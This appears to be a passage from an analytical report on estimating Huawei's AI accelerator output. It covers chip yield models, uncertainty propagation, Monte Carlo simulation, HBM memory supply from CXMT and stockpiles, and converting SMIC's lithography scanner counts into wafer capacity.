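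Yield also depends on the chip's layout. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for products with several dies, multiplies defect density by the "critical area", a fraction of the die's total area, because a speck of dust between two widely spaced wires may do no harm. If an accelerator packs its circuits more tightly than a phone chip does, a conversion based on total area will overestimate the accelerator's yield.

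### Choosing a yield model

The exponential formula, also known as the Poisson model, ignores clustering. It also assumes that every defect causes a fault, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on yield points out. *Economics*, a lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, illustrates the effect of clustering with a wafer of 22 chips, of which 12 work if the defects are scattered and 17 work if they are clustered.

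*Yield Prediction for Integrated Circuits Manufacturing Through Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* tested several models on a manufacturer's wafer maps and found that the Poisson version consistently underestimated the true yield. Leachman considers the Poisson model accurate for dies up to about 25 mm², or when the average die has less than one defect. A 665 mm² die with a 30% yield exceeds both limits, since the model implies an average of 1.2 defects per die.

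The usual remedy is the negative binomial formula, $(1 + AD/c)^{-c}$, in which a smaller clustering parameter $c$ means more clustering. The US industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted it, according to Semiconductor Digest. With $c = 2$, the Kirin phone chip's 70% yield implies a defect density of 0.285 per cm². At that density, the formula gives a yield of about 22% for the 800 mm² die, nearly double the exponential formula's 12%.

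| Formula | Phone chip at 60% | Phone chip at 70% | Phone chip at 80% | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5% | 12% | 27% | 5.4 |
| $c = 10$ | 7% | 15% | 29% | 4.2 |
| $c = 5$ | 9% | 17% | 31% | 3.5 |
| $c = 2$ | 14% | 22% | 35% | 2.6 |
| $c = 1$ | 20% | 29% | 41% | 2.0 |

Accounting for defect clustering raises every yield estimate for the large die and narrows the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. An analyst who uses the exponential formula, which ignores clustering, will therefore tend to underestimate the accelerator's yield and overstate the uncertainty about it.

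Choosing $c$ is harder. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025), a paper on chip layout, cites a value of 10 for 7 nm processes, which implies almost no clustering. Du and colleagues use ranges of 2 to 5 for a 28 nm process and 4 to 8 for a 45 nm one. *Negative binomial yield model parameter extraction using wafer probe bin map data* (1998) found that many of the wafers it analysed had higher values than the literature usually reported. Leachman points out that nobody can calculate $c$ from a single yield and a die area, which is all an outsider normally has. He writes that engineers often use a formula by B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs when fabs lack defect data. This formula gives much the same results as $c = 5$.

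None of these values comes from SMIC. It seems reasonable to treat $c$ as another uncertain input, with a range of perhaps 2 to 10. If the phone chip's yield is 70%, that range gives the 800 mm² die a yield between 15% and 22%. This spread is smaller than the one caused by uncertainty in the phone chip's own yield.

Losses unrelated to die area can matter even more than clustering. A fab may skip a step on some wafers or use the wrong recipe, and a small die is then as likely to fail as a large one. Leachman writes the yield as $Y_S \times e^{-AD}$, where $Y_S$ is the share of dies that survive these "systematic" problems. In a 2002–2003 survey of five chipmakers, he and C. Neil Berglund compared products of different sizes by assuming that half of each product's losses were systematic. Under the same assumption, a phone chip with a 70% yield has a $Y_S$ of 85%, and only the remaining losses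 grow with area. The 800 mm² die then has a yield of 27%, even without clustering.

That is more than double Epoch AI's 12% from the same starting yield. It may be a little generous, since Leachman notes that losses at the wafer's edge are worse for large dies, and an accelerator could have design problems that the phone chip lacks. Still, the survey gives good reason to take such losses seriously, because losses with a recognisable pattern, such as failures around the wafer's edge or in a few bad batches, exceeded random losses in eight of the eleven products for which Leachman reports a breakdown.

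An analyst can avoid most of this trouble by finding yield evidence for the die in question. A yield measured on the 910C's own die can go straight into the production formula, so the choice of yield model doesn't matter. Conversions across a small difference in die area are also fairly safe. Converting from 665 to 400 mm² with $c = 2$ gives yields of 33% and 64%, not far from the 38% and 66% given by the exponential formula.

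### Combining several doubtful inputs

Besides yield, the analyst may be unsure how many wafers the fab starts, what share goes to AI dies and how many accelerators survive packaging. Because the production formula multiplies these terms, each uncertainty is convenient to express as a factor. For example, "32%, within a factor of 1.6" means a range from 32% divided by 1.6 to 32% multiplied by 1.6, or about 20–50%.

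Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and when independent errors add up, their squares add (the rule that statisticians use for variances). The combined factor $F$ for inputs with factors $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ is therefore:

$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + \ldots}$$

The table applies this to the hypothetical fab. The central values are unchanged except for the yield, which is now the geometric mean of the 20–50% range, $\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.50}$, or about 32%. The factors are illustrative, and each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

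| Input | Central value | Factor | Range | $\ln f$ | $(\ln f)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 32% | 1.6 | 20–50% | 0.470 | 0.221 |
| Allocation | 25% | 1.5 | 17–38% | 0.405 | 0.164 |
| Wafer starts per month | 40,000 | 1.3 | 31,000–52,000 | 0.262 | 0.069 |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 1.1 | 73–88% | 0.095 | 0.009 |

The squares add up to 0.463. The square root of that is 0.681, and $e^{0.681}$ is 1.98, so the combined factor is about 2. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate of 1.2 million accelerators a year by 2 gives a range of 0.6 to 2.4 million, provided there is enough memory for them all.

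The range extends 0.6 million accelerators below the central figure and 1.2 million above it. It is lopsided because the estimate is a product of its inputs, so equally large errors in those inputs can halve the output or double it, and doubling changes the number of accelerators by more. For the same reason, the average of all the possible outcomes, about 1.3 million, is higher than the central figure, which has even odds of being too high or too low. An official who asks for "the expected number" could reasonably receive either, so the analyst should state which one it is.

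A common shortcut is to calculate a best case with every input at its high end and a worst case with every input at its low end. Here the four factors multiply to 3.4, which gives a range from about 350,000 to more than 4 million. This is much too wide to be called a 90% range, even though each input's range was one. If the inputs are independent and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, the chance that all four do so at once is one in 160,000. The true output would fall inside the combined range about 99.7% of the time. The best and worst cases are still useful as outer limits, as long as nobody presents them as the likely spread.

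### When the errors are linked

The square-root rule assumes that errors in the inputs are independent. That probably isn't true of yield and allocation if, as Patel and colleagues say, low yields discourage SMIC from making Ascend dies. An analyst who overestimates the yield will then probably overestimate the allocation too, and both errors will push the output estimate in the same direction.

When two inputs are linked, the sum under the square root gains the term $2\rho \ln f_1 \ln f_2$. The correlation $\rho$ ranges from −1, when the errors always offset each other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to +1, when they always move together. In the worked case, raising $\rho$ between yield and allocation from 0 to 0.5 increases the combined factor from 2.0 to 2.2, and raising it to 1 increases the factor to 2.5.

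But yield and wafer allocation could also be negatively correlated. Suppose that Beijing gives Huawei a target of a million accelerators and orders SMIC to supply the dies. A low yield would then force SMIC to allocate more wafers, and a high yield would free some wafers for phone chips. With $\rho$ at −0.5, the combined factor falls to 1.7. The correlation is also negative if the analyst has a reliable count of good dies from another source, because a higher yield then implies that fewer wafers were used to make them.

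Any exact value of $\rho$ for SMIC would be hard to defend. Its direction is easier to argue, because it depends on whether the fab chooses what to make based on commercial margins or government targets. An analyst who can't tell which applies should run the calculation both ways and report how much the result changes.

Errors in estimated yield are also correlated from month to month. An analyst who overestimates January's yield because of a bad source or the wrong die size almost certainly overestimates December's too. If each month's yield is uncertain by a factor of 1.6, the factor for the whole year therefore stays close to 1.6. Treating the twelve monthly errors as independent would shrink it to roughly 1.15 and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

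Mistakes about timing do tend to cancel over a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the wafers, packaging and memory used by the big American chip designers are firmer for whole years than for single quarters. If the model puts a batch of chips in the third quarter when the fab made them in the fourth, one quarter is too high and the other too low, but the annual total doesn't change. (A batch that slips past December is a different matter.)

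### Running a Monte Carlo simulation

The square-root rule gets awkward once the calculation includes clustering, linked inputs or a limit on memory. Most analysts then switch to a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with different random inputs. For the hypothetical fab, it works like this:

1. Write down the production formula and separate the fixed inputs, such as two dies per accelerator, from the uncertain ones.
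2. Give each uncertain input a range and a shape. The shape determines whether values near the middle come up more often than values near the ends.
3. Draw one random value for each uncertain input. If two inputs are linked, draw one first and let it shift the range for the other, for example by choosing allocations of 15–25% when the yield is below 30% and 25–40% when it is above.
4. Put the values into the formula and record the number of accelerators.
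5. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results from lowest to highest. The middle result is the central estimate, and the 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of a 90% range.

Three draws, with values invented for illustration, might look like this:

| Wafer starts per month | Allocation | Die yield | Packaging yield | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 31% | 24% | 78% | 1.00 million |
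| 47,000 | 22% | 41% | 84% | 1.71 million |
| 33,000 | 19% | 28% | 81% | 0.68 million |

The analyst can also estimate how likely the output is to pass a given threshold, which a simple range doesn't show, by counting the share of draws above it. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around the central values in the worked case, about 68% of the draws exceed one million accelerators and 11% exceed two million. In the vocabulary of Directive 203, it is "likely" that the fab can make more than one million and "very unlikely" that it can make more than two million.

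Du and colleagues use this method in their design tool for AI processors. For each process, the tool draws a defect density and a clustering parameter from set ranges, calculates the number of working chips and finds the share of draws that reach the number required. (They call the inverse of this probability "Confidence", which has nothing to do with an intelligence agency's confidence grade.)

In each draw, the tool applies one defect density to all the wafers in the order. If it drew a new density for each wafer, the highs and lows would cancel out over a large order, and the result would look almost certain however little anyone knew about the fab.

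Epoch AI's model of chip components reverses the production formula, dividing the number of accelerators by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield to estimate how many wafers were used. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, whose sales are better known than Huawei's. Each input has a low, middle and high value, and the model makes 10,000 draws. For advanced processes, Epoch AI typically puts die yield between 50% and 85%.

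Two features of the model would carry over well to an estimate for Huawei. The first is that it rescales shares in every draw so that they add up to 100%. Epoch AI has to guess how much of AMD's unsold stock dates from each of three quarters, and three separate random draws would rarely add up to the whole. An estimate for SMIC needs the same rescaling if it splits wafers among Ascend dies, phone chips and other products, since otherwise some draws would allocate more wafers than the fab has.

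The other is a check for impossible results. In some draws, the four companies use more memory or packaging than the whole world produced. For 2025, this happens in about 5% of draws for HBM and almost none for packaging. A small share is tolerable, but a large one would mean some of the inputs contradict each other. Epoch AI also compares its results with outside estimates. Its figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 were 4–13% above SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Nobody has comparably good figures for checking an estimate of SMIC's output.

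### Faults to look for

An official can find many of the weaknesses in a finished estimate without rerunning the model. The easiest to spot is a symmetric range. If the analyst had written the four factors as plus or minus 60%, 50%, 30% and 10% and combined those percentages instead of their logarithms, the result would be 1.2 million plus or minus 84%, or about 0.2 to 2.2 million. The top is close to that of the earlier range, but the bottom is less than a third of what it should be. With slightly larger errors, the range would include negative numbers of accelerators.

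A single yield for the whole year is another warning sign, particularly at a fab that is still learning a process. In Leachman's survey, yield losses fell by an average of 4.0–6.5% a month, depending on the process generation, and the rate for individual products ranged from 1.5% to 12%. Suppose a 665 mm² die starts January with a 30% yield and defect density falls by 4% a month. By December the yield is 46%, and the average for the year is 38%. Using January's figure throughout would undercount the good dies by about a fifth, and using December's would overcount them by about as much. The survey covered much older processes at firms that could buy whatever tools they wanted, so SMIC may well improve its yields more slowly.

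The analyst also has to account for the delay between wafer and accelerator, which Epoch AI puts at five months. Most of the accelerators finished in 2026 would come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, so the analyst needs the yield for those months. Timing can matter more than any other uncertainty in the calculation. When Epoch AI treated published figures for Chinese memory capacity as year-end levels and allowed for the five-month delay, its estimate of what Huawei could make in 2026 with domestic HBM fell to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, a larger difference than any reasonable error bar on yield would have covered.

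Estimates also go wrong when they ignore spare circuits and the sale of partly defective dies. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* deals with this by placing random faults on a simulated die and checking whether the working parts remain connected. A rough version requires only the Poisson distribution. If 20% of dies have no defects, another 32% have exactly one. Suppose 60% of the die consists of repeated blocks that Huawei can switch off. About 19% of all dies would then have a single defect that does little harm, raising the usable share from 20% to 39%.

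This alone could explain the whole difference between CSIS's 20% for fully functional chips and the Financial Times's figure of nearly 40%. But the 60% is made up, and no one has published the real share for an Ascend die. An analyst who adds such a correction also has to check that the original yield counted only perfect dies, or the salvaged ones will be counted twice. An accelerator with some blocks switched off provides less computing power, so the gain in H100-equivalents is smaller than the gain in units.

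A careful simulation can produce too narrow a range if the modelers settle a disagreement between sources before running it. Epoch AI's data on chip sales puts Huawei's 2025 production at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. The top of that range is only 1.4 times the bottom, but the unit counts that Epoch AI considered run from the Commerce Department's 200,000 to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Epoch AI gave more weight to SemiAnalysis's count because that work was more detailed, and thought the official figure might cover only chips made entirely within China.

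Those judgements are sensible, but the range barely allows for the possibility that they are wrong. The research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs, which is roughly 390,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rates and falls outside the range. One fix is to start each draw by picking a source at random, giving more trusted sources better odds, and then sample from that source's range.

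## Finding which inputs matter most

An agency that has time to investigate only one input should choose the one whose uncertainty affects the output estimate most. Sensitivity analysis identifies that input by testing how much the estimate changes when each input changes.

The simplest test changes one input at a time. An analyst sets every input to its central value, moves one to the low and then the high end of its range, records both results, and resets it before testing the next. The hypothetical fab makes about 1.2 million accelerators a year at its central values, and moving the yield changes this number more than moving any other input.

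Each input's share of the total variance is the squared logarithm of its error factor divided by the sum of the squared logarithms for all four inputs. For yield, that is 0.221 out of 0.463, or 48%.

| Input | Output at low end | Output at high end | Share of log variance | Error factor left if known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 0.77 million | 1.92 million | 48% | 1.6 |
| Allocation | 0.81 million | 1.82 million | 35% | 1.7 |
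| Wafer starts | 0.93 million | 1.58 million | 15% | 1.9 |
| Packaging yield | 1.10 million | 1.34 million | 2% | 2.0 |

The last column shows that knowing the yield exactly would only reduce the twofold error to about 1.6-fold. If the yield were known to be 32%, the range would still run from 0.74 to 1.99 million accelerators, because the other three inputs would be as uncertain as before.

Narrowing the yield range helps even if the exact yield remains unknown. Reducing the range from 20–50% to 25–40% removes three quarters of yield's contribution to the variance and leaves an error factor of 1.7, the same error factor that would remain if the allocation were known exactly.

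The ranking depends on the ranges the analyst chose. Allocation would rank above yield if its factor were 1.7 instead of 1.5. The ranking also depends on how the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between yield and allocation, learning the yield reduces the output estimate's error factor from 2.2 to 1.6, because it also provides information about allocation. With a correlation of −0.5, as under a government production target, learning the yield reduces the factor only from 1.7 to 1.6, so evidence about yield hardly improves the output estimate, however uncertain the yield is.

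### When memory is the limit

All of this assumes that the fab's customer has enough memory. To check, an analyst can find the yield at which good dies and memory would allow the same number of accelerators:

$$Y^* = \frac{k \cdot M/m}{12 \cdot W \cdot a \cdot N}$$

The crossover yield is the number of good dies needed to use up all the memory, divided by the number of candidate dies. Above this yield, more good dies do not increase the year's output.

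Suppose there is memory for only 250,000 packages. Those packages require 500,000 good dies, and the hypothetical fab has 9.6 million candidate dies, so the crossover yield is about 5%. Because memory is the limit above that yield, yields of 20% and 50% give the same output. With memory for 1.6 million packages, the crossover is 33%, and yield affects output only at the lower end of its range.

| Memory available | Crossover yield | Output at 20% yield | Output at 32% yield | Output at 50% yield |
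|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 packages | 5% | 0.20 million | 0.20 million | 0.20 million |
| 1.6 million packages | 33% | 0.77 million | 1.2 million | 1.28 million |
| No limit | None | 0.77 million | 1.2 million | 1.92 million |

In the first row, yield, allocation and wafer starts have no share of the variance at all. Nearly everything depends on the memory supply, with a little left for packaging yield, which applies whichever input is short. The ranking in the earlier table is still correct arithmetic, but it ranks the causes of uncertainty about dies that nobody can use that year. (The surplus could go into a die bank, so a high yield this year might raise output later if more memory arrives.)

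In the middle row, where yield starts at 32%, raising it to 50% adds only about 70,000 accelerators because memory runs out. Doubling the memory alone adds nothing because good dies are slightly scarcer than memory. Doing both adds about 700,000. An analyst who changed one input at a time would conclude that neither could raise output much.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst can record which input was the limit in each draw. With the error factors above, logic dies are the limit in about 55% of draws if there is enough memory for 1.6 million packages, and in practically none if there is only enough for 250,000. To get variance shares, the analyst fixes one input at a random value, runs the simulation with the others free, and averages the results, then repeats this with many random values. The variance of those averages divided by the total variance is that input's own share, known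 as its first-order Sobol index. When the shares of independent inputs add up to much less than 100%, the rest comes from inputs acting together, as yield and memory do here.

There is decent evidence outside the models that memory is Huawei's scarcer input. Patel and colleagues report that in 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. That could partly reflect what Beijing thought it could get. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. Higher memory costs alone could explain the increases, but people familiar with the matter also said that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output.

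### HBM has its own yield

Moving attention from logic to memory doesn't get rid of the yield problem. An HBM stack consists of several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and the manufacturer can lose dies on the wafer and whole stacks during assembly. The annual supply of stacks from one manufacturer is roughly:

$$M = \frac{12 \cdot W_m \cdot N_m \cdot Y_f}{h} \times Y_b$$

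Here $W_m$ is the average number of wafers a month that go to HBM, $N_m$ is the number of DRAM dies on each wafer, $Y_f$ is the share of those dies that pass the wafer test, $h$ is the number of DRAM layers per stack, and $Y_b$ is the share of stacks that survive assembly.

The main Chinese manufacturer is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, model its eight-layer HBM3 with a front-end yield of 35% and a back-end yield of 70%, for a combined yield of about 25%. The leading firms have already moved beyond HBM3. For the next generation, HBM3E, two people familiar with the matter said in October 2026 that as little as 20% of CXMT's output was usable, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Popa gives the report's full range as 20–30%, compared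 with around 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix.

These figures are for different products, so they don't quite confirm each other. The 20–30% may also be the share of individual DRAM dies that work, rather than of finished stacks. If so, and if 70% of stacks then survive assembly, the overall yield is only 14–21%.

Yield is lower still for taller stacks. If each of eight layers has the same independent chance of ruining the stack, a 70% back-end yield means each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive. Wang and colleagues expect cracking, warping and heat to get worse in taller stacks, so the real figure is probably lower.

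For CXMT, the share of DRAM wafers allocated to HBM may be a larger source of uncertainty than yield. Epoch AI calculates from SemiAnalysis's figures that CXMT would give 8.6% of its DRAM wafers to HBM in 2026. According to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, industry sources cited by the Korean newspaper ET News put the conversion at about 20% of DRAM output. If both figures refer to wafers, they differ by a factor of 2.3, while the ends of the 20–30% yield range differ by a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the disagreement about allocation would then contribute over four times as much variance as the yield range.

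CXMT has a commercial reason to keep the share of its wafers used for HBM low. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns higher margins. About 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM, and its prospectus lists no HBM project. Wang and colleagues still expect government pressure to move more wafers to HBM, just as a government order could change SMIC's allocation of logic wafers.

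### How two public models treat memory

Patel and colleagues published SemiAnalysis's model in September 2025. For logic, they add the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC to the number that SMIC can make, which depends on its wafers, allocation and yield. For memory, they count HBM stacks. China had procured 13 million foreign stacks, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, these would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

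They expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on about two million memory stacks from CXMT in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if it had memory for all the available logic dies. There were therefore enough logic dies for about 17 times as many chips as the memory allowed. If the other logic inputs were right, SMIC's yield could have been a tenth of what they assumed without changing the forecast.

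HBM yield affects the result because it helps determine how many stacks CXMT can supply, and packaging yield affects it too. Two million stacks divided by eight is exactly 250,000, which leaves no allowance for failed assemblies. With the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses, 200,000 of those assemblies would work.

Epoch AI's September 2026 model estimates output separately for each source of memory and adds the results. It includes two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT needs HBM, while the 950PR uses slower memory, probably similar to the low-power DRAM in phones.

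| Source of memory | Accelerator | Estimated units in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | Huawei's reported shipment plan |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | Past purchases minus estimated use |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | Wafers, yields and Huawei's share |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | Distributors' unexplained revenue |

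Epoch AI bases its estimate of domestic HBM on SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT would allocate 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's, which is a tenth the size of CXMT's.

A rough calculation shows why Epoch AI's timing assumptions cut this part of its estimate fourfold. At 30,000 wafers a month all year, CXMT would start 360,000 wafers. If capacity instead rises in a straight line to 30,000 a month by December, CXMT would start at most about 111,000 wafers early enough for 2026 accelerators, less than a third as many.

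HBM yield also affects the total. If the 240,000 corresponds to a yield of 25%, yields of 20% and 30% would give 192,000 and 288,000. This changes the domestic HBM figure by 20% in either direction, but the 1.5 million total by only about 3%.

The stockpile estimate is much more fragile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, which comes to 166 million gigabytes at 16 GB per stack. It then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, plus what Huawei lost in failed packages. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000.

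Because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, modest errors in either one change it a lot. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the 280,000 would fall to 150,000. A packaging yield of 75%, the figure from CSIS's industry sources, would lower it to 215,000, because more memory would be wasted in both the earlier packages and the remaining ones. Packaging yield contributed only 2% of the variance for the hypothetical fab, but here a drop of five percentage points cuts output by nearly a quarter.

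Epoch AI does not use logic yield directly in its HBM calculations because it assumes that HBM will remain the limit on production through 2028. If logic or packaging ran short first, its figures for domestic output would be upper bounds. In Epoch AI's central case, Huawei's computing output in 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's, rising to 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

The two models give fairly similar estimates of how many accelerators domestic HBM could support, with 250,000–300,000 in one and 240,000 in the other. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis. The models also count different accelerators, and a 910C needs eight HBM stacks while a 950DT needs only four.

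### How the memory estimates could be wrong

Huawei avoided part of the HBM shortage by designing the 950PR for processing prompts, which requires less memory bandwidth than generating answers. In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged memory slower than HBM unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. If Huawei meets its shipment plan, half of the 1.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate will need no HBM.

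The evidence that HBM is scarce therefore has little bearing on half of Huawei's output, and logic yield could matter for that half. At an 80% packaging yield, 750,000 950PRs need about 1.9 million good dies. With 143 candidates per wafer, SMIC would have to use about 2,000 wafers a month at a yield of 54%, or 4,750 at 23%. An analyst who knows that SMIC can spare 5,000 wafers a month on the right process doesn't need a better yield figure to judge whether the plan is feasible. If SMIC can spare only 3,000, the analyst does need one, because 3,000 wafers would be enough at a 54% yield but not at 23%.

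Smuggling could push the estimate either way. To estimate how much memory was smuggled, Epoch AI treats revenue above a baseline at two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, as smuggling and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Popa reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, and Epoch AI's estimate of 230,000 accelerators attributable to smuggling across the two years would fall to about 77,000.

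But CoAsia's and Faraday's accounts would not show HBM that reaches China by other routes. Wang and colleagues describe re-exports through foreign offices and partner companies, and partly assembled modules from which Chinese firms can recover the HBM. Patel and colleagues thought the CoAsia and Faraday route had closed by September 2025, so an agency that watched only those two distributors could miss most of the current flow.

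CXMT could also expand faster than either model assumes. Giving 20% of its wafers to HBM instead of 8.6% would more than double domestic supply if yields stayed the same. But the reported dates suggest that its HBM3E won't add to accelerator production until 2027 or later. Reuters' sources expected limited HBM3E production to begin by the end of December 2026, and with a five-month lag, the first accelerators would follow in spring 2027. The Investor, citing The Information, reports that Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E and that CXMT plans to expand production in 2027. Those customers would compete with Huawei for the supply.

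The newest report casts doubt on the domestic figure for 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer has HBM in volume production yet, and that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs would require about 1.2 million stacks at an 80% packaging yield. Either CXMT and XMC are making more than Downing found, the memory comes from somewhere else, or Huawei is making fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI's figure.

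### Deciding what to investigate

The input with the largest share of the variance is the one that would most improve the estimate if the agency learned its true value. The agency also has to ask whether a better estimate would change anyone's decision. The value of information is how much learning more is expected to improve the decision, and it is zero if officials would do the same thing whatever they learned.

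Suppose officials would change a policy if the hypothetical fab could make more than one million accelerators a year, and the customer has memory for 1.6 million packages. At an 80% packaging yield, one million accelerators require 2.5 million good dies, or a die yield of 26%. That falls inside the 20–50% range, so the die yield could change the decision. The agency only needs good evidence of whether it is above or below 26%. If the threshold were 1.5 million accelerators, evidence about die yield would be useless for this decision, because the memory supply limits output to 1.28 million.

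The quality of the evidence matters as well. If wafer starts and allocation are known, there is about a 25% chance that the yield is below 26%. Officials who assume that output exceeds one million will therefore be wrong about a quarter of the time. A perfect source would eliminate those errors. A source that is right 80% of the time, whether the yield is above or below the threshold, would reduce the chance of error only to 20%, because it would sometimes persuade officials to abandon a correct assumption. At 75% accuracy, the source would provide no benefit at all. (This treats both kinds of error as equally costly. If one is much worse, a weaker source may still be useful.)

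An agency can therefore start with the crossover yield, which takes a few minutes to calculate. If every plausible yield is above it, the agency should focus on memory supply. For Huawei's HBM-based accelerators, that means finding out who made the stacks, how many foreign ones remain, and how many wafers CXMT allocates to HBM. Tearing down several 950DTs would be a cheap start. A teardown of the 910C identified its memory as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, and the same method could show whether the newer HBM is Chinese, though not how many stacks Huawei has.

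If most of the plausible yields are below the crossover, logic production is the limit, and yield and allocation are the inputs most worth estimating more accurately. Yield should come first when SMIC chooses its products for profit, because a better yield figure then also improves the allocation estimate. Allocation should come first when the government sets a quota for accelerators, or when the agency has a source who can see wafer orders but not test results.

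The crossover also changes with the policy under consideration. Logic yield is irrelevant to a forecast of what the hypothetical fab's customer will make under current HBM controls, because the customer has memory for only 250,000 packages. But yield is one of the main uncertainties in a decision about whether to lift those controls, because unlimited memory would add about 570,000 accelerators a year at a 20% yield and 1.7 million at a 50% yield.

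## Weighing yield doubt against wafer capacity and tool counts

Outsiders usually count a fab's tools to estimate how many advanced wafers it can start. Chipmaking tools are large and expensive, and only a few companies sell them, so they are easier to count than working dies. But converting a tool count into wafer capacity takes several assumptions, which together can be as uncertain as the yield.

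### From scanners to wafers

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer. Each wafer goes through the scanners dozens of times, because every layer of the chip needs its own pattern and the finest layers need several exposures. If scanners are the scarcest machines in the fab, they set its capacity:

$$W = \frac{S \cdot H \cdot u \cdot r}{L}$$

- $W$ is the number of wafers per month.
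- $S$ is the number of scanners.
- $H$ is the number of hours in a month, about 730.
- $u$ is the uptime, the share of those hours in which the scanners are exposing wafers.
- $r$ is the number of wafers that pass through each scanner per hour.
- $L$ is the number of exposures each wafer needs.

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) made this calculation for SMIC's first 7 nm fab in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it relies on immersion scanners, which print with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of liquid. The Dutch company ASML holds an estimated 98.7% of the market for these scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*.

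Patel, Ahmad and Xie had heard that the fab would have 15 immersion scanners. ASML claimed its latest model could expose 330 wafers an hour, but the three assumed 165, because they thought SMIC might use twice the dose of light and owned an older model. They concluded that SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 60 exposures per wafer.

The formula gives 30,000 wafers a month only if all 15 scanners run without a break. At an assumed uptime of 80%, it gives 24,000, or about 1,600 per scanner. But the estimate was cautious in another respect, since only about 40 of the 60 layers were critical and older machines could print some of the rest.

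| Assumptions for 15 scanners | Passes per hour | Uptime | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate | 165 | 100% | 60 | 30,000 |
| Same, with downtime | 165 | 80% | 60 | 24,000 |
| Only critical layers on these scanners | 165 | 80% | 40 | 36,000 |
| ASML's full claimed speed, fewer layers | 330 | 80% | 50 | 58,000 |

The highest of these results is 2.4 times the lowest, although the number of scanners never changes. That is almost as large as the difference between a 20% and a 50% yield. An agency with a perfect inventory of a fab's scanners would therefore still need inside information about how the fab uses them. It would also have to check the etching, deposition and inspection tools, because a shortage of any of these would keep output below what the scanners allow.

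### Evidence for the number of tools

The best public evidence comes from a US congressional investigation of five leading toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. The House Select Committee on the CCP published its findings in October 2025 in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which reports that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. The Commerce Department put SMIC on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2020 but continued to grant licences for tool sales to the company.

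Tom's Hardware puts ASML's immersion sales at roughly 130 machines in a typical year. If 2024 was typical, China received at least 66. At 1,600 wafers a month per scanner, those machines alone could support about 106,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. China's advanced output is far lower because memory makers and older logic lines use the same kind of scanner.

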